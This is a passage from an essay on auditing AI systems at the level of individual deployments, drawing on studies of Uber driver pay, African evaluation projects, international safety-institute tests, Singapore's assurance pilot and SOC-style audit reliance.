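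Directly regulating companies that modify models would let a regulator act against a risky modification without waiting for the original developer. The number of these companies makes this difficult. When Williams and colleagues wrote, the Hugging Face website hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which allows modifications, grew from about 1,000 organisations to 18,000 during 2023. Rules for all of them would burden small companies most and be hard to enforce. Many of these companies also know too little about the original model to tell whether they have made it more dangerous.

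The original developers are fewer and richer than those who modify their models. A law could require them to test how their models respond to fine-tuning, vet customers, monitor modifications and cut off customers who break the rules. But they can't foresee every modification, and they might forbid harmless changes to protect themselves or favour their own products. Once they publish a model's weights, they also can't cut off anyone's access.

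Williams and colleagues conclude that legislators will need rules for the original developer and voluntary guidance for everyone. They would add direct duties only for downstream developers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, and only where those duties would meaningfully reduce it. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases of a downstream developer causing concrete harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification was responsible.

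This is a sensible plan for dangerous abilities. If a company fine-tunes a closed model on data about chemical weapons, the developer, which hosts the model, can monitor the training and stop it more quickly than any regulator could. The covert fine-tuning of GPT-4 shows that monitoring can fail, which supports keeping direct duties in reserve. With open weights, the developer's only real opportunity to act is before release, so a regulator would have to rely more on the company that modifies the model.

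The plan works less well for ordinary errors, such as Epic's sorting software putting a patient's message in the wrong category. OpenAI couldn't have foreseen this error, and it couldn't have detected it by monitoring fine-tuning because there was no fine-tuning. Epic probably wouldn't meet the test of raising risk to an unacceptable level, at least as legislators usually apply it to frontier models, so under either option nobody would have a duty to find the fault.

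Laws that regulate systems by their use avoid this gap and reduce the number of deployments that must be assessed. In the EU, anyone who sells software for ranking applicants must assess it, whether they fine-tuned a model, wrote a paragraph of instructions or built the whole system themselves. The EU therefore doesn't need to decide whether a hiring company's prompts amount to a new model. Companies that use the same model to draft marketing emails can ignore the high-risk rules. The weakness of the European approach is that sellers of hiring tools mostly check their own products.

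Williams and colleagues suggest an idea that would improve both kinds of law. A developer could publish a safety case, a structured argument that its model is safe enough under stated conditions, and a downstream developer could meet part of its duty by showing that its product stays within them. The downstream developer could then rely on the assessment, but only for what the original developer had examined. This would work only if customers could check the conditions, such as which tools the model may use, which languages the developer tested and how much fine-tuning the safety case allows for. Epic would learn nothing from the phrase "safe for general use", but if the developer stated that nobody had tested the model on medical messages in Dutch, Epic would know exactly which assessment it still had to do.

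## Who is left out of both kinds of audit

If nobody had tested GPT-4 in medical Dutch, a patient in Groningen couldn't make OpenAI or Epic do it, and probably wouldn't find out that the test was missing. Even with audits of both the model and the drafting tool, the patient would depend on what other people chose to examine.

Job applicants, staff who have to use a tool their employer bought, and many small organisations can also be left out when someone commissions an audit, decides what counts as harm, gathers the evidence, reads the report or demands a repair.

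### Who commissions the audit

Developers, vendors and deployers pay for most audits, and whoever pays usually sets the scope. A small clinic has little power to bargain with its supplier over an audit, and patients and applicants rarely have the money or the access to commission one.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers decide which systems need independent verification, based on criteria such as how many people a system affects, how vulnerable those people are and whether they can contest its decisions. This would help people who can't hire an auditor, although someone else would still judge how vulnerable they are.

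Workers often use tools they did not choose. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute that draws on focus groups with American nurses, Wells and Park (2026) argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without telling them who is responsible for the tools' errors. The report opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real accounts, who spends a week looking for someone who can override the software that schedules her shifts.

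A hospital's managers might commission an audit of scheduling software to find out whether it fills every shift at a lower cost. The nurses might want to know how often it ignores their requests, or whether tired staff make more mistakes. Two honest audits could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the software works. According to The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), call-centre nurses at the health provider Kaiser Permanente say that monitoring tools and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety. Their accounts suggest what an auditor should measure, though they don't measure the effect on patients.

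### Who chooses the harms and the measures

An audit of Uber's pay in Britain shows how much can depend on one definition. Uber's pricing software isn't a foundation model, but the problem would be the same if it were. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues worked for two years with drivers and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. Data protection law in Britain and the EU lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. 258 drivers contributed their copies, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. A session with 15 drivers helped the researchers decide what to measure.

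Uber counts working time from when a driver accepts a job until the passenger gets out. A British employment tribunal, whose view the Supreme Court upheld, also counted the time a driver spends logged in and waiting for a job. Average pay for 2020 to 2024, before costs such as fuel and insurance, was £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's. Drivers at the session called the tribunal's line on the graph "the real line". As with Epic's definition of sepsis, the company's own definition gave a much better figure.

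The choice of average matters too. In 2023 Uber stopped taking a fixed 25% of each fare and began setting the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately. Uber said that its average cut had stayed stable, and the audit confirmed a mean of 25%. But the median had risen to 29%, and Uber took a larger share of expensive trips. An invented example shows why that matters. With a flat 25% cut, a company keeps £12.50 from a £10 fare and a £40 fare together. It then takes 10% of the cheap fare and 40% of the expensive one:

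average cut = (10% + 40%) ÷ 2 = 25%

amount kept = £1 + £16 = £17

The average cut is the same, but the company keeps 36% more money. In the real data, the amount Uber kept after paying drivers, but before its other costs, rose from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour on trips. Of the 114 drivers with records for both the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The researchers can't say how much of this the new pricing caused, because passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed. They are much more certain about the size of Uber's cut, which drivers had suspected the company of hiding.

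People can also disagree about what counts as a harm at all. In *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026), 16 queer people at an AI conference split into four groups and spent 30 minutes analysing one scenario each:

- a therapy chatbot for queer youth
- a free chatbot that chooses advertisements using what people confide in it
- a system that removes sexually explicit images from social media
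- the paid work of labelling hateful material to train such systems

The group discussing image removal asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and whose norms the definition reflected. An auditor who measures how accurately the software applies a definition has already accepted it. The group discussing labelling considered people who don't use the finished product, including queer workers who read abuse about people like themselves all day.

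The participants discussed types of system but didn't test any product, and most of the harms they named already appear in published research. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that they had no technical audit for comparison, so they can't show that the groups found anything experts would have missed.

### Who supplies the evidence

Drivers, patients and users produce much of the evidence about an application, but companies usually hold it. In 2023, a rideshare union in Colorado backed a bill to make companies disclose more about pay, but the bill failed. Some organisers blamed lobbyists who could cite internal company data while the union had anecdotes.

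In *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe the tool they then built with the union. Members had wanted to investigate misleading bonus offers, but drivers would have had to screenshot offers that vanished within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving. An organiser suggested studying the company's cut of each fare instead. Drivers couldn't safely ask passengers what they had paid, because they might lose their accounts if a passenger complained, so the tool collected past trip records from the drivers' accounts through an outside service.

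The union's data covered 76,625 rides by 45 drivers, and the company's average cut was 30%. Drivers who used the tool answered a short survey first. On average, they guessed that the company took 55% and thought 21% would be fair, while the true figure for them was 33%. The audit supported their complaint but showed that they had overestimated the cut, which makes it more believable than a collection of the worst screenshots.

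A right to the data doesn't guarantee that auditors can answer their questions. In the British audit, the field that had contained the passenger's fare no longer did for a year from February 2022, so the researchers couldn't calculate Uber's cut for that period. Uber also provided no identifier linking payments to trips, so the researchers had to match them by time.

Ordinary users can find faults in foundation models without any data from the company. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked 45 students at an American university to look for harmful output from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The tool showed the results of two prompts side by side, and 74% of the 164 reports made such comparisons. One student from Pakistan thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" looked fine until they appeared next to those of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Ten people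 who evaluate generative AI in industry reviewed the reports and found them useful.

The organisers still influenced what the students reported. Students who looked at more of the tool's worked examples reported more harms per prompt, but many of their reports were slight variations on those examples. The researchers had recruited students partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an early version of the tool, so they couldn't learn how well it would work for those communities.

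*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) notes that users can't cover every possible input either, and inventing harmful requests burdens them more than reviewing existing output. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a way to reduce that burden, in which community members share real chatbot conversations and record what they wanted and whether they got it. But people have no conversation to share if a hiring tool rejects them or a neighbour uses a chatbot to write a complaint about them.

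### Twelve African projects and three international tests

People can do much of the work in an evaluation without controlling it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in Africa. They used more than 200 public sources to select twelve evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. Three researchers coded every project separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

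They recorded who decided what to test and how to score it, which they call design authority. They also recorded who controlled the computing power, data, funding and access to models, which they call infrastructure authority. Finally, they judged how independently the African participants could choose, run, publish and continue the work. The projects fell into three patterns:

| Pattern | Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of African participants |
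|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly outsiders | Outsiders | Two international joint tests, an American study of medical models, a Spanish study of fetal ultrasound | None or minimal in the joint tests, not assessed in the others |
| Dependent innovation | Africans | Outsiders, or the project used none | Three sets of language tests (Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench), a critique of a medical test, a review of AI in universities | Partial for the language tests, limited to analysis for the others |
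| Constrained independence | Africans | Africans, at least in part | Sunbird AI (speech recognition), Lelapa AI (a small language model), SAfriSenti (the sentiment of tweets) | High for Sunbird and SAfriSenti, partial for Lelapa |

In the ultrasound study, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans from 120 patients. Ten African co-authors received credit for collecting images, but the design and analysis were done in Spain. The researchers trained their model on a single standard graphics card, so expensive hardware was not the obstacle to doing this work in Africa. Sunbird, a Ugandan organisation, needed only about 20 hours on high-end processors for its study, which it paid for with a grant.

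The Uhura project had more control over its test questions than over its access to the models. An African research community translated two English tests into six African languages, then ran them on commercial models with free credits from OpenAI. Several co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team could publish its results, but it never saw the models' internals, and a provider could have cut off the team's access.

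African participants who had authority over design but not infrastructure never had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this follows partly from their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Some of their coding is also debatable. Their rule treats free computing credits as partial control, and they applied it to Lelapa, but they coded AfroBench, which also used credits, as having no control. Recoding AfroBench would shift the boundary between two of the patterns, but AfroBench's independence would still be only partial.

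#### Kenya's role in the joint tests

To find out whether poverty explained these patterns, Adan and colleagues also coded three joint tests by a network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The network has ten members, mostly from rich countries. The tests took place in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025.

In each test, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Kenya's institute, the only African member, had a small role in February 2025, judging the models' answers in Kiswahili (Swahili) and writing the analysis for that language. In the July test of AI agents, it contributed ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. Only one other institute outside the leadership contributed new tasks. But Singapore's institute ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the instructions for scoring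 them. Of the four institutes outside the leadership that contributed substantially to the design, only Kenya's has no record of running a model.

Canada has no record of running models in any of the tests either, so national income can't be the whole explanation.

The automated scoring also worked worse in some languages than in others. In July, the software's scores for the agents differed from human reviewers' scores in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which model was used. The disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network has no Indian member, and Kenya had no control over the scoring software. Adan and colleagues suggest that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the tools, though they don't claim that this caused the errors. In the February test, however, disagreement was highest for Japanese (18.9%), although Japan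 had helped to lead that test.

The study relies on published documents, which limits what it can show about Kenya. A report may describe the leaders' work in more detail than everyone else's, and Kenya or Canada may have preferred not to run models. The twelve projects aren't a representative sample. Kenya's part in two of the joint tests also counts as two of the twelve, so the comparison isn't fully independent. Adan and colleagues plan interviews to find out how institutes agree on their roles.

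They recommend that each participant in a joint test lead at least one part of it, run models directly, and be free to publish separately and keep using the tools afterwards. They also recommend that organisers check the automated scorer in every language. This check seems the easiest recommendation to defend, because a scorer that misjudges Kiswahili makes the results worse whether or not Kenya wanted a larger role.

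African evaluators are scarce in other kinds of work too. Adan and colleagues report that *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that organisations from poorer regions are consistently underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's effects on society.

### Why it is hard to take part at model level

A developer could invite nurses, patients and Kenyan evaluators to help audit its next model, but they might find it hard to influence the result. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reviews the ways developers already involve outsiders. People rate a model's answers, vote on rules for its behaviour or attack it to find weaknesses. In nearly every case the developer decides what to do with their contributions. When Anthropic polled about 1,000 American adults on principles for a model, it kept those with wide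 agreement and left out the controversial ones, so a minority with an unusual problem could easily lose out.

Suresh and colleagues think there is a "participatory ceiling" on how much power affected people can have over a model meant for almost any use. Companies have little reason to share control, especially when they aren't legally liable for what happens downstream. Even a willing developer can't list everyone the model might affect, because it has so many possible uses. Participants also lack a specific use to judge. A teacher may not know whether "being respectful" or "conveying clear intentions" should matter more in a model's responses, but could say a lot about the risks of a tutoring program in their own classroom.

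Suresh and colleagues propose an intermediate layer, the "subfloor", between the model and its applications. It would cover one domain, such as clinical care or finance, and a non-profit, union, local government or similar body would run it. In their example, patient groups collect and pool recordings of the dialects and accents in their communities to improve and audit a shared speech recognition model for doctors' appointments. The groups also name the risks they care about most, such as errors in the care of Black mothers. Each clinic then tests the tool with its own patients and decides whether to use it.

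This could help small deployers in particular. By pooling their data, clinics could measure error rates for dialects that few patients at any one clinic speak. Patient groups would also have to attend only one process, not one for each clinic.

The proposal is still hypothetical, although Suresh and colleagues discussed each of their three examples with a specialist. They point out that a domain body could itself become too large and remote, and could make it less clear who is responsible for a mistake.

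*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which draws on work with teachers in Hawaiʻi, sketches a browser extension that would let teachers trace where an AI system's statements about Hawaiian culture come from and flag doubtful ones for a more experienced member of the community. It would work with several AI products and wouldn't need any developer's agreement. The workshops suggested that the community should control the tool, but participants reached no consensus on how that should work.

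### Who reads the report and who can demand a remedy

People who supply evidence often don't receive the findings in a form they can use. The public usually gets only a summary or a redacted copy of a developer's audit. FairFare, by contrast, gave graphs and explanations to the union to use in its negotiations.

Even users who run an audit may in effect be working for the developer. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) notes that such audits often aim to give developers technical recommendations, and that many projects consult a community during design but not after release. As a result, a user can report a fault without learning whether anyone fixed it. Developers rarely respond publicly even to professional evaluators, so an individual user is probably less likely to get a public response.

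The Colorado union got a limited remedy. A state law signed in June 2024 requires rideshare companies to show drivers and passengers, after each ride, what the passenger paid and what the driver received, but it sets no minimum pay and no limit on the company's cut. Two of the union's organisers told the researchers that FairFare had helped them negotiate the bill. Calacci and colleagues can't trace any wording in the law to their data. They also found that extreme cases, such as rides where the company kept 80% or more, often persuaded people better than averages did. This calls for some caution, because extreme cases don't show how common the problem is.

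A worker who spots a problem usually can't bargain over it alone. Euronews (2025) reports a call for European law to give trade unions more collective rights, so that they can intervene in disputes over management by algorithm. A union with such rights could ask for an audit, read it and negotiate over the result. Patients and job applicants mostly have no equivalent organisation.

### Objections to wider participation

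Affected people usually lack the access to find out why something went wrong. Drivers suspected that Uber's software sent them fewer jobs after they had turned some down. The researchers found that drivers who had maintained their pay tended to accept slightly more offers, which fits the suspicion but doesn't confirm it. An auditor who could run the software with different acceptance rates might settle the question. Affected people can tell the auditor which test to run, but they can't replace the auditor. Similarly, a panel of patients wouldn't make up for missing access to Epic's prompts.

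Consultation can also be cosmetic. Suresh and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which a powerful organisation involves people to serve its own aims. Whether this is happening depends largely on what the participants can change. The Colorado union helped choose the question and used the answer as it liked, while Kenya could add tasks to the joint test but not set the scoring. An auditor could publish what participants requested and what it turned down. This would help readers recognise an empty consultation, but it wouldn't force anyone to act on the requests or compensate participants for their time. Drivers in Colorado were already wary of signing up.

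Some security findings are too dangerous to share widely. A working method for getting past a model's filters would help an attacker far more than it would help a patient group. The auditor can give the method to the developer and tell everyone else what the fault does, whom it affects and whether the developer has fixed it. A few representatives could read the full report in confidence, but they couldn't then tell the people they represent what had convinced them. This concern applies to only part of an audit, because findings such as hourly wages or error rates in Kiswahili don't help anyone break into a computer.

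The hardest objection to answer is that representatives may differ from the people they speak for. The 16 people in the queer workshop all had technical backgrounds in AI. The 258 Uber drivers, out of about 100,000 in Britain, had volunteered, perhaps because they were already unhappy. Binns and colleagues compared the drivers' ages and sexes with official figures and found them similar but somewhat younger, which can't rule out a difference in attitude. Such differences matter a great deal for claims about how common a fault is or what people want done about it, but less when an audit only needs to show that a fault exists, because one real case is enough. The 21 drivers who earned more after Uber changed its pricing might not want a representative to get the change reversed. Participants in the queer workshop likewise noted that a flawed therapy chatbot may be better than nothing for someone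 who can't safely see a therapist.

### What a deployment-level audit would mend

Affected people are much easier to identify in a deployment-level audit. A hospital knows which patients received a draft reply, and an employer knows whom its software rejected, so an auditor can contact them and ask what happened. OpenAI could not have drawn up such a list for GPT-4. But contacting these people doesn't give them any power over the audit, and an auditor can also leave them out, as in New York's bias audits, where a ratio about applicants can be calculated without speaking to any of them.

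An audit of a deployment would help workers if the auditor watched them use the tool and interviewed them without a manager present. But an employer that commissioned the audit could still exclude staffing and workload. The audit would not help the people who label hateful text to train a model, because they don't work for the hospital or the employer and they finished their work long before. Only an audit of the developer and its suppliers could examine their working conditions.

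A requirement to audit every deployment could make things worse for small deployers. A large hospital group can spread the cost over many sites, while a clinic would have to pay for its own audit or give up the tool. Pooling audit work among deployers in the same domain would help, as would legally requiring suppliers to share information.

Civil society groups would get more relevant findings from audits of deployments, but would have to look in many more places. A patients' organisation can read one report about a foundation model, but it can't follow the audits of thousands of hospitals, particularly if each hospital posts its results on its own website and later deletes them.

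Speakers of languages that the model's tests omitted would benefit from local testing where there are enough of them. A hospital in Nairobi could test a tool in Kiswahili with its own patients and doctors, even if the international tests had left Kiswahili out. Where only a few patients speak a language, local testing would detect frequent mistakes but not rare ones. If the model itself handles Kiswahili badly, the hospital still needs the developer to fix it.

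## How independent audits could be organised around particular applications

If a hospital in Nairobi tested a tool in Kiswahili, it would be checking its own purchase. An independent auditor would remove this conflict of interest. Hospitals, suppliers and developers also need a way to pass findings to one another so that faults in the model get fixed.

Kalkar and three colleagues offer the most detailed plan for such audits. They argue that independent verification organisations (IVOs), which California and Connecticut have begun to provide for, should examine AI hiring tools and classroom tutors as well as frontier models. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in greater demand for this work.

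### Letting the use decide what needs an audit

Under this plan, an IVO verifies a defined service or decision process, such as the ranking of applicants for nursing jobs at one hospital group. It doesn't verify a company, a brand or a family of models. The IVO's record sets out the evaluation boundary:

- the version, its components and the systems connected to it
- the purpose, with permitted and excluded uses
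- the users, the people affected and who makes the final decision
- the data and outside tools that influence the results
- the controls and human oversight that the finding covers
- anything the auditor left out, and how this limits the conclusion

A hospital, for example, would learn from the last item that nobody had tried the tool on messages about children. A new model version or a major change to the software around it would need a fresh review.

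Before anyone hires an IVO, someone has to decide whether the use needs an evaluation and, if so, whether an outsider must carry it out. Sometimes the developer's own tests or existing sector rules are enough. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set the criteria for these decisions, including how vulnerable the affected people are, how severe and reversible the harm could be, and how much the system does on its own. IVOs would apply these criteria but not choose them, so that auditors can't impose their own ideas about which risks matter. If auditors decided what needed auditing, they would also be deciding how much paid work they get.

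The criteria have no weights or thresholds. A tool that drafts letters to thousands of sick people, with a doctor approving each one, looks risky on some of them and fairly safe on others. Lawmakers or a regulator would still have to turn these mixed results into a yes-or-no decision.

### Access, designation and payment

Before testing, the IVO writes a plan that names the question, the version to be tested, the methods and the evidence it needs. A designation and oversight body, which decides who may act as an IVO, checks that the request is proportionate. A company that objects must propose an alternative, and if the two can't agree, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision. The European Union's Digital Services Act already lets online platforms propose other data when researchers ask for access.

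If the IVO never receives the evidence, it can report a finding of "insufficient evidence", so a company can't get a good result by withholding information. Under such a rule, a New York auditor who didn't know the race or sex of most applicants could have reported the same finding instead of publishing an impact ratio for the rest.

Each IVO would be designated for a particular kind of work. An organisation qualified to evaluate classroom tutors couldn't automatically assess cybersecurity, though it could join a consortium that did. The oversight body would re-examine some finished audits, including a random sample, and an IVO whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. Individual evaluators would take proficiency tests like those in forensic laboratories, with some test cases hidden among their ordinary work. IVOs couldn't sell advice or repairs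 to the companies they evaluate.

Companies would pay compulsory fees into a pooled fund. A separately governed administrator would choose the independent verification organisation (IVO), compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough, and pay the IVO as it completed agreed stages of the work. A company could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked expertise, but couldn't pick its own. The IVO would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original auditor could block spending from it.

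Kalkar and colleagues cite, among other precedents, the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies and is funded by compulsory fees. Those fees pay for the board, but the companies still hire and pay their own auditors. The Gujarat pollution trial is a closer precedent, because the researchers assigned auditors at random and a central fund paid the auditors.

The plan is less clear about who would pay for a small clinic's audit. Frontier developers would pay into the fund first, and organisations that adopt AI would join later on a sliding scale, but no amounts are given. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the bodies the plan relies on don't exist yet.

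### Possible hosts for the audits

An IVO could be a large firm or a single consultant. Mökander and colleagues list five kinds of organisation that could audit language models, each with a precedent in another field. They discuss the strengths and weaknesses of two of these, private firms and government agencies. The table's entries for the other three are inferences from how such bodies get their money and members.

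| Host | Precedent | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm, chosen and paid by the audited company | Accounting firms | Under pressure to innovate in a fast-moving field | Needs its clients' goodwill to stay in business |
| Government agency | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Uniform, independent checks before release | Can be slow, and other countries may not accept its judgement |
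| Industry body, funded by member companies | British Safety Council | Knows the sector and can share costs | Depends on the companies it examines |
| Non-profit, funded by grants and donations | Rainforest Alliance | Has no product or client to protect | Donors influence its subjects, and donations may not cover thousands of applications |
| International organisation, funded by governments | International Atomic Energy Agency | Can be legitimate in many countries | Far from any particular workplace |

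An international organisation looks like the worst fit for auditing applications, though it might suit a model sold all over the world. A government agency couldn't examine every hiring tool, but it could decide which ones need an audit and act on the results. Private firms and non-profits could supply most of the auditors, and the firms would depend much less on their clients' goodwill if a pooled fund chose and paid them. A country could therefore combine several kinds of organisation.

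Application audits could also be built into existing sector procedures. Mökander and colleagues suggest adding them to the testing and certification that medical devices already go through. The reviewers can recognise clinical harm, and in many cases they can legally keep a product off the market. The FDA also lets a manufacturer describe in advance the changes it plans to make to an AI device and how it will test them, which suits products whose models keep changing.

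A tool that drafts replies to patients may not count as a medical device. Even if it does, a reviewer who examines the product before hospitals buy it can't learn how neurologists in Groningen will use it. Device review could therefore cover the product, but someone else would still have to examine how each hospital uses it. Most hiring software has no comparable approval process for audits to build on.

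### Accreditation and insurance

A hospital that needs an auditor has to know which firms are competent. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on interviews with 15 people who had experience of AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. It distinguishes certification, which confirms that a person or product meets set criteria, from accreditation, which confirms that an organisation is competent to carry out assessments.

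Nearly all the interviewees thought accreditation and certification would help, but they disagreed about who should certify auditors, and many suggested their own organisation. They broadly agreed that governments or national accreditation schemes should support the process, because otherwise companies with other motives could take it over. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms, since auditing an AI system at a bank requires different knowledge from auditing one at a social media company.

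An accredited auditor can still apply a weak standard. Several interviewees criticised ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, because it mostly checks whether a process exists, not how good it is. One auditor said a company could meet some criteria "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount".

In November 2025, BSI (2025) announced that it was the first body accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, to certify companies against ISO 42001. BSI sells the certificates, so it has a commercial interest in their reputation. Its accreditation is a reason to trust that it applies the standard properly, but a certificate for a hospital's management system doesn't show whether the hospital's chatbot gives the right drug doses.

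Insurers could create demand for audits without a new law. Fire insurers were losing money because of faulty wiring, so they helped fund Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in Chicago in the 1890s. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, now publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and offers insurance linked to audits against it. Kalkar and colleagues also expect insurers to use IVOs' findings when deciding what to cover.

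An insurer loses money if it trusts a bad audit, so it has more reason than most audit buyers to want an accurate one. It could also put more pressure on a developer than a single hospital can, since one faulty model update might produce claims from hundreds of hospitals at once. But it also wants to sell policies, so it has a reason to set a standard that most customers can pass. It also has no financial reason to care about harms that don't lead to claims, such as the rejection of a job applicant who never learns that software was involved and so never sues.

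### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025 Singapore began testing applications with a much simpler arrangement. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), brought organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications together with outside firms that could test them. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 applications and 16 testing firms. About half the organisations were in Singapore and the rest were in eight other jurisdictions.

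The applications included an airport chatbot, a tool that drafts emails for a bank's wealth managers, and software that screens job candidates. All but one were live, some for only a few users. Five served people outside the organisation, and in 12 a person checked the output as part of normal work.

The testers had to examine the technical behaviour of the whole application, not just the model inside it. They did not examine the organisation's procedures. Each deployer decided which risks mattered most, and some deployers and testers paired up on their own. There was no common pass mark. These were therefore outside evaluations, not audits in the strict sense. The organisers chose not to see the test results, so the pilot can't show how many applications worked well, but it is much more informative about what such testing involves.

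Testers rarely used standard model benchmarks, except to check for offensive or harmful content in applications open to the public. For the candidate-screening software, they measured the impact ratio by sex, by race and by both together, as in New York. Finding or creating suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. In five cases, confidentiality, privacy or security rules limited access to data, system prompts or even the application itself, so testers may not see everything they need even when a company has invited them.

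Most testers used a few hundred test cases. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Such tests can find common faults but not rare ones. One of the testing firms, Guardrails AI, states in the report that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 10,000 test prompts. That is too few. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is

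1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000. The corrected number strengthens the firm's broader point that blind testing on this scale is impractical.

The most useful case for hospitals came from Changi General Hospital, whose application summarised medical reports and recommended how often to check on each patient. The tester, Softserve, first compared the final output with a medical expert's answer. It then added two checks inside the application. One compared the facts the model had extracted with the expert's list. The other used ordinary code to run the extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines and find the correct recommendation for those facts. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the application misapplied the guidelines. An auditor who sees only the final output can't tell whether the application made that mistake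 or misread the report.

Human reviewers and language models acting as judges each scored results in 13 or 14 of the cases. Model judges are cheap and fast, but someone has to compare their scores with experts' opinions. The pilot report gives the example of an automatic quality score that may give every fact in a summary the same weight, although a wrong number of polyps from a colonoscopy could make the whole summary useless.

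#### What followed the pilot

The pilot became a permanent programme in July 2025. According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each test lasts up to three months and results in a published case study or report, but not regulatory approval. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026. Changi General Hospital took part again, this time with a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about diagnosis, treatment and drug doses.

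Singapore has also started accrediting firms that test AI, and AI Verify Foundation has named the first group. The accreditation scheme is one of three initiatives that IMDA announced on 14 October (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). Another was a guide to testing AI agents, which covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). In April, Singapore had proposed an international standard for testing generative AI systems (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026).

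AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes a free, 12-month accreditation for AI testing firms. A firm has to show technical competence, a good track record, sound finances and enough capacity, and commit to doing business in Singapore. The listed criteria don't include independence from the client. The accredited assessments also don't cover differences between deployments, problems that arise when a product connects to other companies' systems, or later updates. The programme is open about these limits, but they exclude much of what an application audit is for.

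Practice elsewhere isn't much more developed. According to UK AISI, the international network of government AI institutes agrees that evaluators should test whole systems, but considers how best to do so an open question.

### How one audit can rely on another

An auditor at a hospital shouldn't have to examine GPT-4 from scratch. Financial auditors solved a similar problem long ago. When a company outsources its payroll, its auditor needs to know that the wages are right, but the auditors of hundreds of customers can't all inspect the payroll firm. The payroll firm therefore hires its own auditor to examine its controls and write a report for all the customers. In the United States this is called a SOC (System and Organization Controls) report. Cloud computing companies use a related kind to show customers how they protect data.

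A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists each test and any failures.

The report also lists controls that the customer must run because the supplier's controls depend on them. For example, a payroll firm can calculate every payslip correctly and still pay a former employee if the customer never removed that person from the list. The customer's auditor has to check that the customer runs these controls, that the report covers the right period, and that the supplier's auditor is competent and independent. The customer's auditor remains fully responsible for their own opinion, even when they rely on the supplier's auditor.

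A SOC report on a supplier can include the controls of the supplier's own subcontractors or leave them out, but it has to make clear which. If Epic's auditor left out OpenAI, a hospital would know that it needed a separate report on GPT-4.

The comparison with payroll has a limit. A payslip has one correct total, while a model's error rate depends on what people ask it, so a list of working controls wouldn't tell a hospital enough. To be useful to other auditors, a report on a foundation model would need to contain:

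- the exact version and settings tested, and how much notice customers get before a change
- results for each type of case and each language, with sample sizes
- the attacks that the auditor tried, and which ones worked
- what the auditor didn't test or wasn't allowed to see
- what the customer must do, such as having a person check every output, and what would invalidate the results, such as fine-tuning the model or giving it new tools

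The developer would have to let customers' auditors see all of this, in confidence where necessary. If it released only a summary and a redacted copy, as the Illinois law allows, those auditors might have little to rely on. No one could rely on even a thorough report if its auditor had a stake in the model's sales.

Information also has to pass back up the supply chain, as in the three-layered blueprint. To act on a fault found in a hospital, the developer needs the model version, the settings, an estimate of how often the fault occurs, and an example that reproduces it. The hospital usually can't send a real patient's message, so the auditor might write a fictional one that triggers the same mistake. The software supplier should first try the example with different prompts, because the fault may be in the instructions it gives the model.

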